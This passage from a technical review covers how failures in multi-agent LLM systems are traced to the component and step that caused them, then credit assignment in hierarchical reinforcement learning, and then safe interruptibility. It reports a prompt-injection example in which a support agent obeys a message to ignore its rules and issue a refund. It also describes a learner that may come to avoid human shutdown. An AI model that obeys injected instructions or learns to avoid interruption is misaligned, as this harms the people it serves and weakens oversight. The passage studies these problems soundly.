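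The two rules will often conflict in agents with a proposer and a corrector, because the proposer acts first. When the corrector misses one of the proposer's errors, a correct proposal would usually also have prevented the failure, and at an earlier step. The earliest-error rule therefore almost never assigns responsibility to the corrector for missing an error, only for spoiling a good proposal. The missed-check rule assigns responsibility to the corrector instead of the proposer whenever the corrector had a duty to catch the error. In the example from the previous section, where the proposer made 100 errors and the corrector missed 20 of them, the earliest-error rule would attribute all 20 failures to the proposer, while the missed-check rule would attribute them all to the corrector.

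Each rule also misses a different kind of decline. A checker could stop checking altogether without receiving a label under the earliest-error rule. A planner could become much more careless without receiving one under the missed-check rule, as long as a checker was responsible for catching its errors. Developers who track these labels over time would need to use both rules to notice that one component had started to rely on the other.

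The missed-check rule depends on what each component was assigned to do, because those duties determine which chances of recovery count. If the checker had been told only to confirm the plan's format, the planner would be responsible again. Chen and colleagues' formal definition omits this condition and counts a failure as inevitable only once every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, that would excuse almost every error before the last action, since a language model's output varies and the executor might happen to look up the museum's free day itself.

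### What a log leaves out

TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs, taken from 380 runs of Magentic-One, CaptainAgent and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent, which fixes software, is a single agent, so Chen and colleagues treat its planning and tool-use modules as the components. Three experts labelled the runs using the same rule and the full record, but they often disagreed about where a run went wrong. Before they discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

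Who&When's logs record what each component wrote but not what it received. If an executor enters the wrong date, for example, the log may not show whether it misread the plan or never received the part with the date. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures using such logs.

To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o search the TraceElephant records for the responsible component and step, with different parts of the record hidden:

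| Information available to GPT-4o | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system or its components | 57% | 23% |
| No component inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The loss is larger for identifying the faulty step than for identifying the faulty component, which GPT-4o can often infer from the components' roles. All these figures come from tests in which GPT-4o was also told the right answer to the task or whether the software passed its tests. Without that information, accuracy from the full record fell to 59 per cent for the component and 26 per cent for the step.

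In Magentic-One, early errors were harder to find than later ones. GPT-4o found 8 per cent of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of the timeline, 19 per cent of those in the middle third and 52 per cent of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad division of the task may have no visible effect until a later step fails. This would make a planner's errors harder to find than an executor's. Planners were responsible for 18 to 29 per cent of the failures across the three systems.

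Rerunning the agent helped only slightly. GPT-4o suggested up to three faulty steps, and the system replayed the run up to each one, then added guidance to avoid the suspected error. Accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent for identifying the faulty step and from 65.9 to 66.7 per cent for identifying the faulty component. The reruns covered only the next three steps, because Chen and colleagues had found that many tasks would fail later even after a good correction. The reruns therefore tested whether the agent's behaviour improved over those steps, which is weaker than testing whether the error was decisive.

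### Editing a step and rerunning the whole task

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When, those with tasks from GAIA, and considered the labels uncertain in 14 of them. They gave three reasons, and some runs had more than one:

- In 9 runs, the agent made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible decisive error.
- In 5 runs, poor coordination made it unclear which component was at fault.
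- In 7 runs, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

One run shows the first two problems. The Orchestrator made four plans in turn. The first had WebSurfer scroll through a website to find a page, and the second had it use the site's calendar. During the second attempt, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist. WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting that the control was missing.

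Models appear to do worse when the labels are uncertain. GPT-5's answer matched the Who&When step label in 53 per cent of the 15 clear cases but only 7 per cent of the 14 uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44 and 24 per cent. The review is one team's reading of the logs, but a gap this large suggests that some of the models' apparent errors are disagreements with doubtful labels.

The original prompt also reduced the models' accuracy. With it, GPT-4o gave a step number higher than the number of steps in the log in 14 per cent of the Magentic-One runs. Numbering the steps and adding the experts' guidelines raised its accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 6 to 24 per cent.

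Ma and colleagues' alternative, DoVer, treats each attribution as a hypothesis to test:

1. A language model divides the log into attempts, each of which begins with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model suggests a faulty step and component and gives a reason.
3. The model turns the suggestion into an edit, which changes either the Orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions to an executor.
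4. The system restores the state just before the suspected step, applies the edit and lets the agent continue. It does this three times for each edit.

The edited reruns succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time on the Magentic-One tasks from Who&When, 27.5 per cent on a set of easier GAIA tasks, and 49.0 per cent for a team of maths-solving agents in another framework, AG2. The same failed task can have several edited reruns, so these rates are not the share of failed tasks that DoVer repaired. For comparison, Ma and colleagues had a model criticise and revise the final answers to 26 failed GAIA tasks, and this repaired none of them.

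A failed rerun counts against a hypothesis only if the agent followed the edit. Across the three sets of Magentic-One tasks, DoVer tested 234 hypotheses. It confirmed 49, because at least two of the three reruns succeeded. Another 16 led to clear progress but too few successes for confirmation. Ma and colleagues counted 46 as refuted because the agent followed the edit but made little or no progress. The other 123 were inconclusive, usually because the agent did not carry out the edit.

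In one refuted case, the model had blamed WebSurfer for failing to find a data file. The edit told WebSurfer to open the file, which it had already done, and the task failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edit told WebSurfer to jump to the end of an article, which linked to the paper the task was about. WebSurfer had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page. Ma and colleagues then gave it such a tool and improved its handling of PDF files, after which DoVer's edits to the Orchestrator's messages solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

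DoVer edits only the Orchestrator's messages, so every repair it finds is a change to the planner's output. A better instruction may save a run by working around an executor's weakness, such as by sending WebSurfer to a web page instead of a PDF. The repair shows that the planner could have prevented the failure, but the executor may still be the component to fix.

### Why several repairs can work

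Ma and colleagues found that different edits could each repair the same failed task. One reason is that an agent that makes four attempts fails only if all four fail, so fixing any one of them is enough. Another is that a failure may require several errors in a row. Removing either the false fact or the checker's approval would have prevented the wrong museum booking.

In both situations, the counterfactual test yields a set of errors, any of which a developer could have corrected. Choosing one to blame requires another rule, based on timing, duty or seriousness. That rule may be useful, but rerunning the agent cannot show that the choice was right.

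Other failures can't be repaired by a single change. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that tests pairs of changes as well as single changes, and aims to find all the smallest repairs. To limit the number of reruns, it tests a pair only if the two events come from different agents, neither influences the other, and both feed into a common later step. For example, it would test a pair of wrong figures that two research agents gave to the same report writer, but not a plan and the action that follows from it, because the plan influences the action. The method could therefore miss a failure that requires fixing both a bad plan and a bug in the executor.

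Whether a repair works also depends on the steps that follow it. Zhang and colleagues' definition makes the later steps correct, whereas a rerun normally leaves them to the same fallible agent. Suppose a corrected plan calls for a calculation that the executor gets wrong half the time. The planner's error is decisive if the executor is assumed to be perfect, but the corrected plan succeeds in only half of the reruns with the actual executor. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) studies the related problem of developers choosing repairs by testing them with one executor and then deploying them with another. A repair that works well with a strong executor may be of little use to a weak one.

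### Telling a repair from a lucky rerun

Because language models vary in their output, a failed agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. Suppose unedited reruns succeed 30 per cent of the time. A useless edit would then have a $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66 per cent, chance of passing a test that requires at least one success in three reruns, and about a 22 per cent chance if the test requires at least two. *Repairs for Whom?* cites research in which many apparent repairs had succeeded by chance.

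*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a lenient test of this kind. It tries three replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 per cent) in maths, programming, web research and medical research. But it re-executed the changed steps only for the programming tasks, and a model predicted the outcome for the others. On the programming tasks, it repaired 41.2 per cent of failures, while asking the model to criticise and rewrite its own program repaired 80.3 per cent. The rewrites changed more of the program, but they show that a high repair rate does not require finding the faulty step.

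*ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a placebo control. The system restores the agent's situation just before the suspected step and checks that every earlier observation matches the original exactly. It then lets the same agent continue after either the replacement action or, as the placebo, its own original action. If the agent succeeds in 50 per cent of runs after the replacement and 30 per cent after the placebo, the replacement raises the success rate by only 20 percentage points. This method requires an environment that responds identically each time, which a live website may not do.

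*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposed correction. It keeps everything before step $k$ unchanged, lets the same model choose step $k$ again, and continues the run to the end. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes, which shows the share of reruns that end badly. Since the original run ended badly, a share clearly below 100% means the outcome was sensitive to what happened from step $k$ onwards.

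Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose that resampling each step had these effects:

| Step chosen again | Reruns that end in a wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% |
| Decide to refund | 60% |
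| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision only because rerunning from the lookup also lets the model decide again. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which he calls the *point of commitment*. Here that is the decision to refund, since issuing the refund only carried it out.

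This rule can reproduce the missed-check verdict for a proposer and a corrector without any information about duties. Suppose the museum planner gets the free day wrong 10 per cent of the time and the checker misses 20 per cent of such errors. Resampling from the planner's step would produce a wrong booking in 2 per cent of reruns, while resampling from the checker's step would do so in 20 per cent. Both steps have large effects, and the checker's step is later, so it is the point of commitment.

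If the checker never questions the planner's facts, resampling the checker's step has no effect, and the planner becomes the point of commitment. If the planner also makes the same mistake every time, resampling any step has no effect. Resampling therefore finds decisions that might easily have gone differently but misses consistent faults. This is a serious weakness when components adapt to each other, because a checker that has come to approve everything would escape blame, while one that usually catches errors would be blamed for a rare miss.

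When errors interact, effects measured one step at a time can add up to more than the whole failure, as they did for components in the previous section, so Shah uses Shapley values to divide the total among the steps. In an artificial test where a failure needed two errors, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step received about zero, for a sum close to the known total of 0.91. Shah's tests use artificial examples and simulated tools. They exclude agents whose tools have real side effects, because repeated runs to explain one refund could issue many more.

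### Keeping the experts' disagreements

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that forcing experts to agree on one faulty step discards useful information. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 runs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. They judged every step, explained any fault they found and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert considered a cause of failure, all three identified only 16.2 per cent, two identified 27.8 per cent, and just one identified 56.1 per cent.

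Some of these disagreements are about strategy. In one example, one analyst expects the agent to search the web before doing anything else, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code. They therefore disagree about whether an early coding step is a mistake, and a more detailed log would not settle the question.

MP-Bench replaces the single label with a ranking of steps by how many experts flagged them. A model reads each log three times, and its own ranking orders the steps by how often it named them. The score compares the two rankings and gives most weight to the top places, with 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs, where random choice scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter CaptainAgent runs, where random choice scored 0.31. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

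In and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated language models because they assumed a single right answer. The results partly support this because the models do much better than chance. But a ranking score is not comparable with an accuracy figure, and 0.44 is far from a perfect match. Some of the disagreement may also come from experts' mistakes, since nobody reran the agents to check which flagged steps, if corrected, would have fixed the failure. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which steps to test first.

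### Accuracy of the newest methods

In Zhang and colleagues' first results, GPT-4o correctly named the faulty component in 53.5 per cent of cases and the faulty step in 14.2 per cent. The two figures come from different methods, because GPT-4o was best at naming the component when it read the whole log at once, and best at naming the step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first error.

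*CatchBench* (2026) gives the most recent results for frontier models that only read the log. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2 per cent of failed runs, while the best method that used the structure of the run and no language model reached 21.1 per cent. In repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50.0 per cent. These newer models do much better than GPT-4o did in early tests, but they still miss about half of the decisive steps.

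Other researchers add more structure to the search. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a model works backwards from the visible failure to the information that fed into it, then forwards to see where an error entered and whether a later step corrected it. The model also looks for loops in which the agent makes no progress. It chooses among up to four candidates by judging, without rerunning the task, whether correcting each would have saved it. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a specialised network on labelled failures. The network combines information about each step and the component that took it.

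| Failed runs | Method and model | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| | Liao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| | Liao and colleagues, GLM-4.7 | 67.2% | 25.9% |
| | Liao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.4% | 24.6% |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% |
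| | Liao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| | Liao and colleagues, GLM-4.7 | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| | Liao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 40.5% |
| TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues, trained network | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| | Gemini-3.1-Flash | 62.0% | 23.3% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.3% | 32.7% |

The trained network scored highest, but on a different test. An automated process created the labels in TracerTraj, partly by planting errors in runs. Planting an error makes its location certain, but planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

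Liao and colleagues' results have a different limitation. When several corrections seem likely to work, their method divides responsibility by set rules, such as between the component that wrote the plan and the one that executed it. A higher score on Who&When can therefore come partly from matching the experts' conventions more closely, rather than from identifying the cause of the failure more accurately.

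Identifying the faulty component is also easier than identifying the faulty step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a component may act many times in a run, so a method can identify the right component but the wrong step. In an agent with only a planner and an executor, random guessing would identify the right component half the time.

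Verdicts that are unreliable for single runs can still be useful in aggregate. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each Magentic-One component was blamed across all the system's runs. WebSurfer was blamed most often by the experts and under all three of the methods tested, although those methods led to the wrong step in more than 90 per cent of the same runs.

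## Dividing credit between levels that are both still learning

Training has to divide credit between components automatically, many thousands of times, while those components are still changing. Researchers have studied this problem closely in hierarchical reinforcement learning. If a subgoal leads to a poor result, the high level may have chosen it badly, or the low level may not yet have learned to reach it.

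### How the two levels learn

In HIRO, the system from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, training repeats this cycle:

1. The high-level policy observes the state $s_t$ and outputs a subgoal $g_t$, which is a change in the robot's position and posture. The destination is therefore $s_t + g_t$.
2. The low-level policy chooses an action at each of the next $c$ steps. As the robot moves, the formula $g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$ adjusts the subgoal so that the destination stays the same.
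3. After each action, the low level receives the reward $-\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$, so it loses more the further the robot is from the destination.
4. After $c$ steps, the high level receives the task reward from all of them. The system stores a record of the states, the subgoal, the actions and the reward.
5. Both levels train on samples of their stored records.

If the high level sends the robot into a dead end, the low level still gets a good reward for reaching it, because it doesn't receive the task reward. The high level's reward depends on both the choice of subgoal and how well the low level pursued it.

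### Why the high level's records go out of date

Suppose the high level sets subgoal $g$ in state $s_t$. The probability that the robot ends up in state $s_{t+c}$ is

$$P(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, g) = \sum \prod_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \mu^{lo}(a_i \mid s_i, g)\; p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i),$$

where the sum covers every sequence of actions and intermediate states, $\mu^{lo}$ is the low-level policy and $p$ is the physical environment. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, derive a formula of this kind. It extends the earlier one-step formula for a proposer and a corrector to $c$ steps. Because the formula contains $\mu^{lo}$, every update to the low level changes where a subgoal leads, a problem called *non-stationarity*.

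For example, a robot that has barely learned to walk may fall over whenever its subgoal lies beyond a doorway. Later it can walk through easily, but the stored records still pair that subgoal with a fall, so a high level that trains on them will learn to avoid the doorway. The stored rewards could be just as low if the doorway really led to a dead end. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, compare the two levels to a manager and a worker whose shared vocabulary keeps changing its meaning.

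Old records can stay in use for a long time. HIRO keeps 200,000 of them for the high level, so if each covers ten steps, the oldest are two million steps old. Discarding records sooner would reduce the problem, but the robot would need more experience, and HIRO already takes a few million steps to learn its harder tasks.

### Changing one level at a time

The simplest solution is to keep one level fixed. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, calls learning the components separately a straightforward approach. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) gives the low level no learnable parameters. The high level's environment is then fixed, so any change in its results must come from its own choices or from chance.

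A fixed low level can also limit what the agent can do. In one test, HIRO's developers trained the low level on random subgoals for two million steps, froze it and then trained the high level. The frozen version beat full HIRO at a simple task in which a simulated four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs. It did worse on harder navigation tasks, which need different movements at different stages. A low level that keeps training can learn these movements as the robot reaches new places.

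Manenti and Iannelli prove that two levels learning together will settle at a Nash equilibrium if the low level learns much faster and some technical conditions hold. The high level's step size must shrink to zero relative to the low level's, so that the low level has time to adjust to each change in the subgoals. The proof also requires a finite number of states and actions, and fresh data from the current policies, so it does not cover agents like HIRO that reuse old data. In their grid-world test, speeding up the high level made learning faster, but speeding it up too much could keep the agent from finding the best policy.

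### Two ways to rewrite a record

The two classic repairs keep the old records but change the subgoal written in them. HIRO looks for a subgoal that would make the *current* low level take the recorded actions. For a low level whose output is a single action plus random noise, this means choosing

$$\tilde g = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu^{lo}(s_i, g_i) \rVert^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the subgoal $g$ adjusted for the robot's movement up to step $i$. HIRO compares only ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in state that the robot actually achieved, and eight random variations on that change.

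The alternative is Hierarchical Actor-Critic, or HAC, which Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. HAC replaces the subgoal with the state the robot reached:

$$(s,\; g,\; r,\; s') \;\longrightarrow\; (s,\; s',\; r(s'),\; s').$$

The record then looks as if the high level had chosen $s'$ and a perfect low level had reached it.

A small example shows how the two differ. A robot starts on square 0 of a corridor and can move east or stay still at each of four steps. The high level sets square 4 as the subgoal. The low level moves east twice and then stays still, so the robot ends on square 2. By the time the high level trains on this record, the low level has improved, but it still stops one square short of every subgoal.

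To apply HIRO's formula, we count a move east as 1 and staying still as 0. With square 4 as the subgoal, the current low level would move east at all four recorded positions, which gives an error of 2. Square 2 gives an error of 1, because the low level would stop at square 1. With square 3, the low level would reproduce every recorded action, so HIRO chooses that square.

| Version of the record | Subgoal | Recorded end | Where the current low level would end |
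|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Square 4 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
| HIRO | Square 3 | Square 2 | Square 2 |
| HAC | Square 2 | Square 2 | Square 1 |

Only HIRO's version is accurate for the current low level. HAC's would be accurate if the low level were perfect, and the original describes an earlier low level, which has since changed.

The repairs therefore assign blame differently. HIRO makes the high level responsible for working around the low level's present faults. In the corridor, the high level would learn to set square 3 as the goal when the robot needs to reach square 2. HAC makes the high level responsible only for choosing a good destination, and leaves the low level to correct every miss through its own training. HIRO uses the actual low level as its baseline and HAC uses a perfect one, which is the same choice that changed the Shapley values earlier.

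HIRO's rule leads the high level to adapt to a weakness in the low level that may disappear. Once the low level learns to stop on its target, subgoal 3 leads to square 3 and the rewritten record is wrong again. HIRO therefore has to keep relabelling as the low level changes, and Gürtler and colleagues note that its random candidates add noise each time. HAC's record never needs to be changed again, but it may encourage the high level to set subgoals that the low level can't yet reach.

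### What the repairs assume

HIRO's formula compares actions only at the states in the old record, but a small difference in an early action would take the robot to a different state, where the low level might act differently again. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, try to reduce this accumulated error by simulating the movement with a learned model of the environment. They also object that HAC's new subgoals fit the past low level instead of the current one. In the corridor, those subgoals fit neither, since the old low level reached square 2 when its subgoal was square 4.

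A standard statistical correction would leave the subgoal alone and weight each record by how much more or less likely its actions have become:

$$w = \prod_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \frac{\mu^{lo}_{\text{now}}(a_i \mid s_i, g_i)}{\mu^{lo}_{\text{then}}(a_i \mid s_i, g_i)}.$$

The HIRO paper reports that weighting each record by how much more or less likely its actions have become gave results too variable to be useful. The weights for each action multiply, so a ten-step record counts about 58 times as much if every action has become 1.5 times as likely, and about a thousandth as much if every action has become half as likely.

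In HAC, the high level's reward must depend only on where the robot ends up, because nobody knows which path a perfect low level would have taken. Levy and colleagues therefore give the high level a reward of $-1$ for each subgoal until the robot reaches the final goal, and 0 when it does.

HAC also has to handle subgoals that are too far away. Because it records only places the robot has reached, the high level learns nothing about distant subgoals and may wrongly give them high values. HAC therefore tests a fraction of its subgoals by having the low level follow its current policy without random exploration. If the low level misses the subgoal, HAC stores an extra record with the original subgoal and a penalty of $-H$, where $H$ is the number of actions allowed. A failed test in the corridor would add a record that pairs square 4 with a penalty of $-4$.

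The effect depends on why the low level missed:

- If even a perfect low level could not have reached the subgoal in time, the penalty is the only evidence about it, and its value falls towards $-H$.
- If a perfect low level could have reached it but the current one cannot, the value falls only slightly, because HAC also has many rewritten records that treat the subgoal as achievable.

Testing makes the high level partly responsible for what the low level cannot yet do. HAC did worse in experiments without the tests, and also when it penalised subgoals missed during random exploration.

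The two papers' experiments support different rules. HAC clearly outperformed HIRO on three simulated tasks, including balancing a pendulum and moving a robot arm. But HAC also rewrites the final goal in its records to get more successful examples, and HIRO does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subgoal rule.

HIRO's developers tested a variant that replaced each subgoal with one close to the change the robot had achieved, much as HAC does. In Ant Push, the ant has to move a block out of its way, and in Ant Fall it has to push a block into a chasm and walk across. The variant succeeded in 56 per cent of Ant Push runs and 1 per cent of Ant Fall runs, compared with 92 and 66 per cent for HIRO. However, the variant lacked HAC's subgoal tests. The reward in these tasks also depends on the ant's path, because it adds up the distance from the target at every step, and HAC's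 rule was not designed for such rewards.

### When a faster low level causes failures

Gürtler and colleagues found that HAC's repair can fail even when the low level gets better. Suppose a robot has to board a moving platform that reaches the edge of a gap after eight time steps. The high level sets the edge as the subgoal, the low level reaches it in eight steps, and the robot boards the platform. With more training, the low level reaches the edge in five steps, before the platform arrives, and the high level's next move sends the robot into the gap.

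HAC records the same subgoal for both runs, because the robot reached the edge each time. But the platform ends up in a different place each time, so the same choice appears to have different consequences. Gürtler and colleagues prove that HAC's rewriting gives the high level consistent data if a subgoal specifies the entire state. Here the subgoal would have to include the platform's position, which the robot does not control. HIRO avoids this particular problem by setting a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, whereas HAC sets one as soon as the low level succeeds.

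Neither level has become worse at its job in this example. The high level makes the same choice as before, and the low level reaches its subgoal sooner, as its reward encourages. The problem is in the interface between them, which specifies where the low level should go but not when it should arrive.

In Gürtler and colleagues' system, HiTS, the high level sets a *timed subgoal* $(g, \Delta t)$, and the low level earns a reward only if the robot is at $g$ after exactly $\Delta t$ steps. If the robot doesn't affect the moving parts of the environment, this fixed duration determines where they will be when the high level next chooses a subgoal. Gürtler and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the rewritten records are consistent throughout training.

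In a platform game, HiTS reached a success rate of about 86 per cent, while HAC levelled off at around 40 per cent. Some HAC runs found a solution and then lost it as the low level improved. In a simulated tennis task, HAC's performance started to fall after about 1.5 million steps because its low level had become too fast for precisely timed shots. HiTS returned about 40 per cent of balls to the target area within 20 million steps.

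A tennis racket affects the ball, so the proof does not strictly apply to the tennis task, although it holds between contacts. HiTS learned to end a timed subgoal close to the moment of impact. It also uses HAC's tests of difficult subgoals, whose penalties become outdated as the low level improves.

### Rewarding predictable subgoals

Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, argue that relabelling treats only the symptoms of non-stationarity. They propose that the high level prefer subgoals that the current low level can reach reliably. In their example, a robot can reach both a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction, but it reaches the junction more consistently, so the high level should favour the junction.

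S3 trains a network to predict where the low level will end up after each subgoal, and penalises the high level according to the spread of those predictions, $\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, g_t)$. This makes the high level responsible for choosing subgoals with uncertain outcomes. But spread measures only how consistent the low level is. The low level in the corridor always stops one square short, so its spread is zero and the high level would receive no penalty. Srivastava and Jerath mention another possible measure, the distance by which the low level misses its subgoal, which would detect this fault.

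After five million steps, S3 succeeded in 37.4 per cent of Ant Fall runs, compared with 5.9 per cent for HIRO. On Ant Push, the difference was small and uncertain, with S3 at 18.6 per cent and HIRO at 13.4. This fits the idea behind the method, since a slightly misplaced block in Ant Fall can make the rest of the task impossible.

### Learning about the original subgoal

Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, object to both classic repairs. Two low-level policies may reach the same place but collect total rewards of 1 and 10 along the way, so HAC should not treat their results as interchangeable. HIRO can handle such rewards, but changing the subgoal in a record also changes which subgoal the high level learns about. In the corridor, HIRO updates the value of square 3, and the record provides no direct evidence about square 4,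 which the high level chose. In the trained agents Liu and Jing examined, only 27.9 per cent of relabelled training inputs kept the original subgoal.

Their method, HTB, works with single steps instead. A move east from square 2 leads to square 3 whichever policy chose it and whatever the subgoal was, so old single steps remain valid. HTB combines them with the current low level's choices to estimate the value of any subgoal. Leaving out the end of an episode, the equations are

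$$Q_k(s,g,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \begin{cases} V_{k-1}(s', g') & \text{if } k > 1 \\ \gamma V_c\big(s', \pi^{hi}(s')\big) & \text{if } k = 1 \end{cases}\right], \qquad V_k(s,g) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu^{lo}}\left[Q_k(s,g,a)\right].$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps left before the next subgoal, $g'$ is the same destination as seen from the new state $s'$, and $\pi^{hi}$ is the high-level policy. $Q_k$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and then following the current policies, and $V_k$ is the average of $Q_k$ over the current low-level policy's actions. The estimate includes $k$ because the value of an action can depend on how many steps are left. For example, if a subgoal earns 1 point per step only while it is active, it is worth 2 points with two steps left and 1 point with one.

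Given subgoal 4 in the corridor, the current low level would move east from squares 0, 1 and 2 and then stop on square 3. The old record contains the first two moves, but the move from square 2 to square 3 has to come from another run. HTB can then estimate what subgoal 4 would achieve now, without rewriting the high level's choice. If no run includes that move, the estimate depends on how well the network generalises.

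A chain of one-step estimates can also accumulate errors, so HTB gives one-step updates a weight of only 5 per cent in the main experiments. The other 95 per cent goes to multi-step updates, which use the rewards recorded up to the next subgoal. The multi-step updates can use HIRO-style relabelling, so HTB supplements relabelling rather than fully replacing it.

In tests with ten million steps and five random seeds, HTB succeeded in 32.8 per cent of Ant Fall runs, compared with 9.6 per cent for Liu and Jing's own version of HIRO. The 95 per cent interval for the improvement was 8.8 to 39.2 percentage points. On Ant Push the rates were 14.0 and 0 per cent, but the interval included zero. Their other comparisons help to separate the effects of the one-step updates and relabelling:

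| Task | HTB, with relabelling | HTB, without | Multi-step updates only, with relabelling | Multi-step updates only, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 32.8% | 24.4% | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| Ant Push | 14.0% | 0.8% | 13.2% | 0% |
| Reacher-v1, reward only at the goal | 32.4% | 96.1% | 92.8% | 95.4% |

The one-step updates account for much of the gain on Ant Fall but almost none on Ant Push. On Reacher-v1, a simpler goal-reaching task, relabelling did little harm by itself but great harm when combined with one-step updates. Liu and Jing found that the two kinds of update changed the network in much less similar directions when relabelling was on, which may explain why the combination was so harmful. One-step updates also reduced success from 35.0 to 19.4 per cent in a maze with a reward only at the goal. The results support learning about the original subgoal in some tasks, but not as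 a general rule.

HIRO's scores vary so much between papers that only comparisons within one paper are informative. Its developers reported 66 per cent on Ant Fall, but Srivastava and Jerath measured 5.9 per cent and Liu and Jing 9.6 per cent. The original figure is for the best policy found at any point in ten million steps, while Liu and Jing measured the final policy and Srivastava and Jerath trained for only half as long. Differences in the code may also have affected the scores.

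HTB's theoretical guarantee also assumes that the agent observes everything that affects what happens next. In Liu and Jing's Ant Push and Ant Fall tests, the agent could not observe the position of the movable block. Two records could therefore contain the same state and action but different results, because the low level had pushed the block to different places earlier in the run.

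## How a proposer learns when its actions are overridden

A corrector that overrides actions directly affects the proposer's training, because the proposer suggests one action and receives the result of another. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked whether a learner that people keep interrupting will learn to avoid interruption.

In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it back indoors, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, and the robot may learn to stay indoors even though nobody wanted it to.

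Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, not as an event in its environment. If $\pi$ is the robot's policy and $\pi^{INT}$ is the policy that the person imposes, the robot follows

$$INT^\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\, \pi^{INT}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta I(s))\, \pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\theta$ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. A learner is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during training, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. A safely interruptible robot would therefore keep trying to go outside.

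"Interruptibility" is now used more broadly than in Orseau and Armstrong's definition, which covers only what the agent learns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, using controls the agent cannot tamper with.

### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the idea to any kind of correction. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, a function $P_A$ that gives the probability of each executed action:

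$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s).$$

The *virtual policy* $\pi$ determines what the proposer suggests, and the *empirical policy* $\dot\pi$ describes the actions taken after correction. If the corrector sees only the state and the proposed action $u$, then the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \sum_u C(a \mid s, u)\,\pi(u \mid s)$, where $C$ is the corrector from the first section.

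$P_A$ can also depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activations or tests the policy in simulation before letting it act. It can also represent unintended changes, such as those caused by a damaged motor.

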